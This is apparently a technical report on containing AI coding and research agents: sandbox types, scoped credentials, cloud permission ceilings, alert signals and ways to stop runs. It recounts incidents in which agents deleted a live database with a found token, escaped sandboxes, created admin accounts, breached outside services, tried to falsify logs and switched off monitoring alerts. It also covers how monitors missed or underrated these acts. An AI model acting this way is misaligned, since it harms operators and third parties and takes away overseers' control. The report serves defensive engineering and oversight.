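MicroVMs start without a noticeable delay. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives approximate start-up times of 300 milliseconds for Docker without root, 200 for gVisor and 100 for Firecracker. Most of Docker's delay probably comes from the software around the container, not from the container itself. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) measured 44 milliseconds for runc, the low-level program that creates a container, and 61 when a processor-heavy job ran beside it.

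Loading packages adds far more to startup time than the choice of sandbox type does. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a container with three common Python packages took 17.4 seconds to start on a machine that had no copy of the image. Downloading and unpacking the layer that contained the packages took 15 of those seconds. A 200-millisecond difference between sandbox types is about 1% of the total.

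The difference matters more if the runtime starts a new sandbox for every command. By Wang and Zheng's figure, Firecracker would add 5 seconds over fifty commands. Their system, Sandlock, starts in about 6 milliseconds because it confines an ordinary process without a VM or control groups. It limits memory by intercepting the process's requests to the kernel, but they say control groups are still stronger against code that tries to exhaust memory. Sandlock is therefore better suited to preventing accidents than to stopping a determined agent.

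gVisor costs more while the agent is working. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents deployed in healthcare, reports 2 to 5 extra milliseconds for each new connection and 20% to 40% more overhead when reading files in sequence. That is negligible next to a model response that takes 500 milliseconds or more, though not for a file-heavy test suite.

A microVM's main memory overhead is memory that its programs no longer use but the host hasn't reclaimed. If the pydicom test suite, which briefly needed 4 GB, ran in a VM, much of that 4 GB could stay tied up on the host after the test ended. *ParaCell* (2026) describes VM-based containers as a poor fit for such bursts.

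*Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) changes the VM so that it reports to the host when a tool has finished or the agent is waiting for the model, and the host can then reclaim unused memory. On six recorded tasks with each of three coding agents, this cut the agents' memory use on the host over time by 34% to 45% and lengthened their running time by 1% to 5%, compared with VMs that already reported freed memory to the host. Tide doesn't weaken the memory cap, because a VM that sends false reports can keep memory it no longer needs but can't grow beyond the size the host gave it.

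### Docker's sandbox as an example

Docker's local sandbox gives the agent `sudo` rights inside a virtual machine and keeps the proxy and network rules outside it. The agent's containers run on a private Docker daemon in the VM, so the agent doesn't need access to the host's daemon. A developer changes the network rules with a command on the host. If the company manages the rules centrally, its rules take precedence over the developer's. No policy setting can give the agent access to the host's Docker daemon or to host files that haven't been shared with the sandbox.

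The weakest part is still the shared project directory, where the agent can edit scripts that later run on the host. These include Git hooks, which Git runs automatically when, for example, a developer commits a change. The hooks run with the developer's rights on the machine where the network rules are set, so the agent could affect its limits without escaping from the VM.

Docker can also run a sandbox without sharing a project directory. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) goes further by giving the agent a copy of the project in a microVM. The agent's changes come back as a patch, and a separate program that the agent can't reach decides on each file before anything is written to the real project. Sensitive files need explicit consent. This stops the agent's changes from reaching the real project automatically, although a person can still approve a harmful script.

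Changes inside Docker's VM persist through restarts until someone deletes the sandbox. A team should therefore create a new sandbox for each task, or the next task may start with whatever the last agent installed.

All of this assumes that the host is secure. Abdollahi and colleagues drop that assumption. They put the supervisor in a second virtual machine and use processor hardware to stop even the host's operating system from reading either machine's memory. The agent's file and network requests all go through the second machine. In a prototype on a development board, the speed of the connection between the two machines was 51% to 70% lower than with a supervisor in the agent's own VM. The design protects the policy, the credentials and the logs, but it offers no guarantee against denial of service, so it doesn't replace limits on compute.

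### Credentials the agent can use but not keep

Every credential an agent can use extends its reach beyond the sandbox. There are four common ways to limit this.

A narrow role permits only the actions the task needs. The checkout agent's role might let it read and write test orders in one database but not delete the database.

A short lifetime limits how long a leaked credential is useful. If someone finds a one-hour token in a log the next day, it will have expired. But an agent can do a lot of harm in an hour, and expiry doesn't limit an agent that can issue itself new tokens. On July 19, agents at OpenAI recovered a credential-signing key that earlier agents had left in the package server's cache, and used it to create new administrator credentials. The service that issues tokens, and its signing key, must therefore be somewhere the agent can't reach.

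Each run should also have its own identity. If a hundred agents share a credential, the company can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the other 99, and the server's log doesn't show which agent did what. OpenAI removed the shared package-server credential from new workloads when it rebuilt the server in early July. Agents got out again two days later through a different flaw, so companies that use separate identities still need to fix the software.

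Finally, a proxy can add the secret after a request has left the sandbox. In Ghosh's system, programs in the VM have only a meaningless placeholder. The proxy replaces it with the real secret only if the request is going to a destination on that secret's list and the placeholder is in the expected header, a labelled field at the start of a web request. The proxy also blocks the secret elsewhere in the traffic it can read and removes it from responses. The system passed all 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks, including one for this substitution, but he wrote both the software and the checks, and the software is a first version.

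The proxy prevents theft of the secret better than it prevents misuse. The agent can't copy the secret and use it later from another machine, but during the run it can do whatever the secret permits at that destination, unless the proxy also restricts the requests themselves.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent working in a staging environment deleted a company's live database with a token meant for a minor administrative job. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* identifies the company as PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, and the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April.

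The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used a token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said he had created the token to add and remove web domains, and that nothing had warned him it could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

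Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the newest backup PocketOS could initially recover was three months old, so car rental companies lost the bookings made since then. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered, according to Financial Express.

Nearly all of these details come from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers. Railway's chief executive replied publicly that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", which supports the basic story. The agent's confession is weaker evidence, since a model asked to explain its actions afterwards may write something plausible rather than accurate. The safety rule cited in the confession also concerned destructive Git commands, so it may not have covered deleting a storage volume.

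A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the deletion. A short lifetime would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it. A proxy that added the token to every request to Railway would have let the deletion through. Filtering by web address might not have helped either, because Railway's interface uses GraphQL, which normally handles every type of operation at a single address. Backups in a separate account that the token couldn't access would have made the loss much easier to repair.

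### Ceilings in the cloud account

If staging has its own cloud account, its credentials have no rights over the live system unless someone grants them. The account also has its own bill and provider quotas, so a runaway test can't use up capacity that the live system needs.

A permission ceiling then limits what anyone in the staging account can do, whatever their role says:

effective permissions = permissions granted ∩ permissions under the ceiling

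The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both sets. If the ceiling excludes creating machines, the agent can't create one even if an administrator grants it every permission. On Amazon's cloud, a company can set such a ceiling for a whole account from a separate management account, so even an administrator of the staging account can't remove it.

For an agent that tests and fixes code, the ceiling should exclude at least the following.

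| Right to withhold | What the agent could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Creating machines | Get compute outside its memory and processor caps |
| Creating load balancers or public addresses | Open internal systems to the internet |
| Changing network routes or firewall rules | Give its sandbox a way around the proxy |
| Creating accounts, roles or keys | Get wider access that outlasts the run |
| Requesting higher quotas | Raise the provider's limits |

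OpenAI's load balancers show why the ceiling has to cover the whole account. The agents that created them on July 19 had captured tokens for the company's secrets store, cloud identity service and software build system. Narrowing the agents' own role would have made no difference, because they were using other systems' credentials. An account-wide rule against public load balancers would have applied to those credentials too.

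OpenAI afterwards applied controls that prevent anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers. It is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. The responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Revoking an agent's original credential isn't enough if the agent has been able to create others.

Legitimate projects need load balancers, so a limit on creating them needs an exception. Companies often leave this work to the build system, but at OpenAI the agents had a token for that system, so exempting it might have let them create load balancers too. It is safer to make such changes from a separate account whose credentials never enter the agents' environment.

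Provider quotas limit the damage if the ceiling has a gap, but they often apply separately in each region. A quota of 32 processors in each of 20 regions permits 640 in total, so the company should disable the regions it doesn't use.

### Do agents need broad rights to be useful?

Developers give agents broad rights partly because nobody can list in advance everything a task will need. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them the agent's code used new packages after the first turn. The agent decides each step only after seeing the previous result, so even a careful developer would have missed some of these packages.

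Restrictions also have a downside if they make people give up on sandboxes. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) reports an informal survey of 68 people who used coding agents, fewer than 40% of whom ran them in a sandbox. Respondents reported obstacles including difficult installation and having to set up their tools and logins again. Prasakis recruited from his own professional network and university, and treats the result as anecdotal.

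An agent may discover partway through a task that it needs another library, which is a good reason to give it broad rights inside the sandbox. With root in a microVM and access to a package mirror, it can install the library without asking anyone. But needing a Python package is a poor reason to give it broad rights outside the sandbox, such as permission to create cloud accounts.

Granting rights for one task at a time works reasonably well when the agent rarely needs more. In Ghosh's system, a connection to an unlisted host waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it on the host machine, where the agent can't approve it itself. Three such requests could delay a supervised task by six minutes, and all three would fail overnight if nobody was there to approve them. For routine additions, a program outside the sandbox could issue a temporary role for a named resource, as long as the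 request stays under the account's ceiling.

Wang and Zheng describe a supervisor that automatically withdraws an agent's network access for the rest of the run once it detects that the agent has moved from installing packages to running tests. They warn that detecting this change from a program's name is unreliable, because hostile code can use another name. If the supervisor might miss the change, it's safer to install and test in separate sandboxes.

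The objection is strongest when the task is to change the infrastructure itself, such as setting up a new staging environment. The agent can write the configuration and leave a separate system to apply it after review, but then it can't quickly try something, see the error and correct it. If that speed matters, the company can give the agent broad rights in an empty, temporary cloud account with low quotas and no links to other systems. The company would lose little if the agent broke everything in that account. Machines in the account could still flood a stranger's website, so it also needs limits on outbound traffic that the agent can't change.

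## How is excess use noticed and stopped?

Staff notice excess use by comparing an agent's activity with what its task should need. They can then slow the run, freeze it, disconnect it or kill it. Warnings only help if someone acts on them. During a test at OpenAI, a security tool raised an alarm on June 27, 2026, but staff let the test continue. The alert that led them to stop it came 22 days later.

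### What each signal misses

Processor and GPU use is the easiest signal to collect. An administrator records what normal runs of a job use and looks into runs that differ. Claude Code averaged 13% of one core in Zheng and colleagues' measurements, so an agent that keeps eight cores busy for an hour on a similar task is worth checking. But on a server that trains models, the GPUs should be busy all day, so a cryptocurrency-mining program can pass for normal work. Local readings also leave out any machines the agent has rented elsewhere.

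Connection logs record which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data passed. A port sweep, a type of scan, appears as a burst of short, mostly failed connections. The log is much less useful when an agent works through a permitted service. If the agent gets a package server to fetch web pages, the sandbox's log shows only ordinary connections to that server.

The UK AI Security Institute noticed the unauthorised actions in its tests because of unusual traffic volume. In an August 4 post, OpenAI (2026) says the institute began the evaluation on July 25, detected unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. However, monitoring traffic volume does not detect harm that takes very little traffic.

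A new destination is one that earlier runs of the same task never contacted. Flagging new destinations works well for the checkout test, which needs only a handful of destinations, but poorly for an agent with open web access, because nearly every run visits new sites. It also misses misuse of familiar destinations such as Hugging Face, which an AI company's servers may contact every day for good reasons.

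Unusual identity-related requests to the control plane, linked to the package server's roles, triggered OpenAI's July 19 alert. A code test rarely needs to create accounts or change permissions, so alerts on such requests should produce few false alarms. But they tend to come late, because an agent that can make these requests already has a powerful credential.

Outside victims can complain only if they notice the problem and know whom to contact. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on June 18. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later in a review of its models' activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that. A company can make it easier to complain by putting a contact address in its agents'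 web requests and having someone read the messages.

Any of these signals can also produce too many alarms. Suppose a company has 1,000 runs a day and sets a threshold that 1% of normal runs exceed. If one run a week involves excess use, staff get about 70 false alarms for each real one and will probably start to dismiss them. Requiring two independent signals, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, cuts the false alarms to one every ten days. But the company misses any case that shows up in only one signal, such as mining on a GPU server that is always busy.

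### Tying each action to one run

An alert is hard to act on if nobody can tell which run caused it. After the firewall flagged ROME's cryptocurrency mining and tunnel, the team had to match timestamps to find the training episodes responsible. *Let It Flow* reports that the training metrics had shown no earlier sign of the problem. Such metrics mostly measure how well a model does its tasks, so they can look normal when a run mines cryptocurrency but still passes its tests.

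Without dates, nobody outside the team can work out the delay. The firewall eventually detected the problem, but the first diagnosis was wrong. The team's sandbox service could also report the resource use of any running sandbox, but *Let It Flow* doesn't say whether anyone compared those readings with what the tasks needed.

Matching an alert to an agent by time is slow, and it works poorly when many agents are active. If 200 agents are running when an alert arrives, staff can't tell from the timestamp alone which one caused it. It is better to give each run an identifier and have the proxy, the firewall and the cloud provider record it with every action. The identifier should come from a credential or network address that belongs to that run alone, because an agent could write a false identifier in its own log. Machines and accounts that the agent creates should carry the same identifier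 so that staff can find them later.

The agent must also be unable to edit the logs or switch off the alerts. OpenAI says the July agents tried to falsify their records, but none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. But Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that agents on two internal coding tasks at OpenAI weakened or turned off monitoring alerts.

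### OpenAI's missed chances

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July 19.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What staff did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet | OpenAI reports no shutdown | Decision |
| June 27 | Port-sweep alert | Traced it to an evaluation and let that continue | Decision |
| July 4–5 | The package server failed, and an alert followed | Rebuilt the server, then resumed tests on July 7 | Detection, then decision |
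| July 8–18 | OpenAI reports no internal alert | Let the tests continue | Detection |
| July 19 | Alert about identity-related calls | Began stopping runs after 5 hours 34 minutes | Speed of response |

The June 27 alert came promptly, at most 28 hours after agents gained administrator rights on the package server. Responders correctly worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The staff may have thought the activity was part of the test, since a hacking test produces scans by design.

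Stopping that evaluation would probably have prevented the outage a week later. It might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because agents in other workloads had already found a way through the same server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen this a month before the alert.

By July 5, responders knew that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights. They closed the routes they had found. The June responders had identified the message board, but the incident response leaders still didn't know about it or grasp its importance. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, and agents were on the internet again less than 47 hours later.

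Detection then failed for about eleven and a half days. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitors for misbehaving models weren't running during these evaluations. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, six days before OpenAI's own alert.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including sensor credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and gained root on the server's host machine at 15:59. A working pause within an hour of the alert would have come before both events.

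### Ways to stop a run

| Action | What it preserves | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The run and all its work | The harm, more slowly |
| Freeze | Files, memory and the option to resume | Rented machines and jobs on other servers |
| Cut the network | Running processes and local evidence | Local processor and memory use, and anything already started elsewhere |
| Revoke credentials | The sandbox and its contents | Access through other credentials, and sometimes through tokens already issued |
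| Kill | Files, if the disk survives | Anything outside the killed group of processes |

Freezing is usually the best first step when staff aren't sure what is happening. Linux can freeze a whole control group, and the host can pause a whole virtual machine. If the alarm was false, the agent continues from the same point, although some of its connections may have timed out. If the runtime is outside the sandbox, staff also need to pause it, or the model may receive only a failed command and try another tool.

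OpenAI describes a similar monitor for long-running agents. It reads the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

Killing a process discards its memory, which may hold the only copy of a program the agent never saved to disk. Staff should save the machine's state first if they can safely. Throttling preserves the most work but is a poor response to a break-in, because an intruder needs very little bandwidth.

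Killing every process in the agent's control group does not remove jobs the agent added to the server's scheduler, cloud machines it rented, or accounts it created. The scheduler will still start those jobs later, outside the group, and another agent may find an account's password in a shared file.

During the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders ended six pods that the agents had created, disabled 311 package-server repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed the 22 administrator accounts. One of those accounts still existed more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using models from the research model's family. They later found another saved version of the model still handling a little traffic, and shut it down on July 29.

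A sensible order is to freeze the run and cut its network access, revoke its credentials, and then search the control plane's log for everything created under its identity. Staff should repeat the search for any accounts they find, since those may have created others. They can then delete the leftover accounts and resources and kill the run.

### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

Under new response times that OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, Fortune (2026) reports. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the requirement covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6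 Sol. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

The second target matters more because it changes what happens when staff are unsure. On June 27 the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the monitor had rated the alert as severe, the evaluation would have had to stop unless staff could show that nothing was wrong.

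The first 30 minutes, for the alert, begin when a monitor detects the problem, which may be some time after the agent acts. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a reviewer model that checks the most advanced training runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. On that schedule, if an agent acts just after one check, 30 minutes could pass before the next check, another 30 before the alert and another 30 before a decision, for a total of 90 minutes.

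OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task type, so responders don't have to find each run separately. Another planned system would end an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages don't respond.

OpenAI tested its monitors by replaying the July incident with them switched on. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI ran it itself and had already studied the incident when it expanded the monitors. OpenAI's timeline puts the agents' first internet access, on July 8, about 76 hours before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, so the times in the replay were probably measured from a later escape.

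In a real incident on September 20, an agent in training reached a public chatbot through DNS lookups. Mediafax reports that the monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours had passed. The two targets allowed 45 minutes in this case, so the stop came more than an hour and a half late. According to an account that relays Fortune's reporting, OpenAI's automatic stop also failed, and engineers had to end the run by hand.

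OpenAI then found similar cases whose severity its monitors had underrated. In some, requests had left the sandbox, but the monitors treated the connection as failed because the agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for. A request that leaves the sandbox should count as a breach even if the response is useless.

### How much happens before a person reacts

OpenAI has said that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Earlier cases give a rough idea of what that requires. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13, an average of 163 an hour. The table applies this rate and three others to OpenAI's target and its two actual response times.

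| Activity | 60 minutes (target) | 150 minutes (September 20) | 334 minutes (July 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent's spending | more than $50,000 | more than $125,000 | more than $278,000 |
| Web requests at Fastly's peak of 39,000 a minute | 2.3 million | 5.9 million | 13 million |
| Data sent at 10 megabits a second | 4.5 GB | 11 GB | 25 GB |
| Actions against Hugging Face | 163 | 408 | 909 |

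An hour is probably fast enough to interrupt a break-in like this one. The agents took more than three days to get from their first internet access to Hugging Face's data, and hours more to gain administrator-level access there. A faster model would leave less time, and some intrusions need only one step.

An hour is far too long to let overspending or a flood of requests continue, so automatic call budgets and rate limits have to act within seconds. People can investigate afterwards. It is also reasonable to freeze a run automatically when it does something a test never should, such as creating an administrator account. If the company with 1,000 runs a day froze ten of them by mistake for 20 minutes each, it would lose a little over three hours of agent time, whereas killing them would throw away all ten runs.

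OpenAI's October system can stop affected workloads before anyone investigates, at least for critical threats. After the failure on September 20, rehearsing the stop is an obvious precaution. A team can include a harmless but forbidden connection in a test run, time how long it takes for every process to freeze, and then check the cloud account for anything still running. It should also run the test at night, when a small company may have nobody awake to answer the alert.
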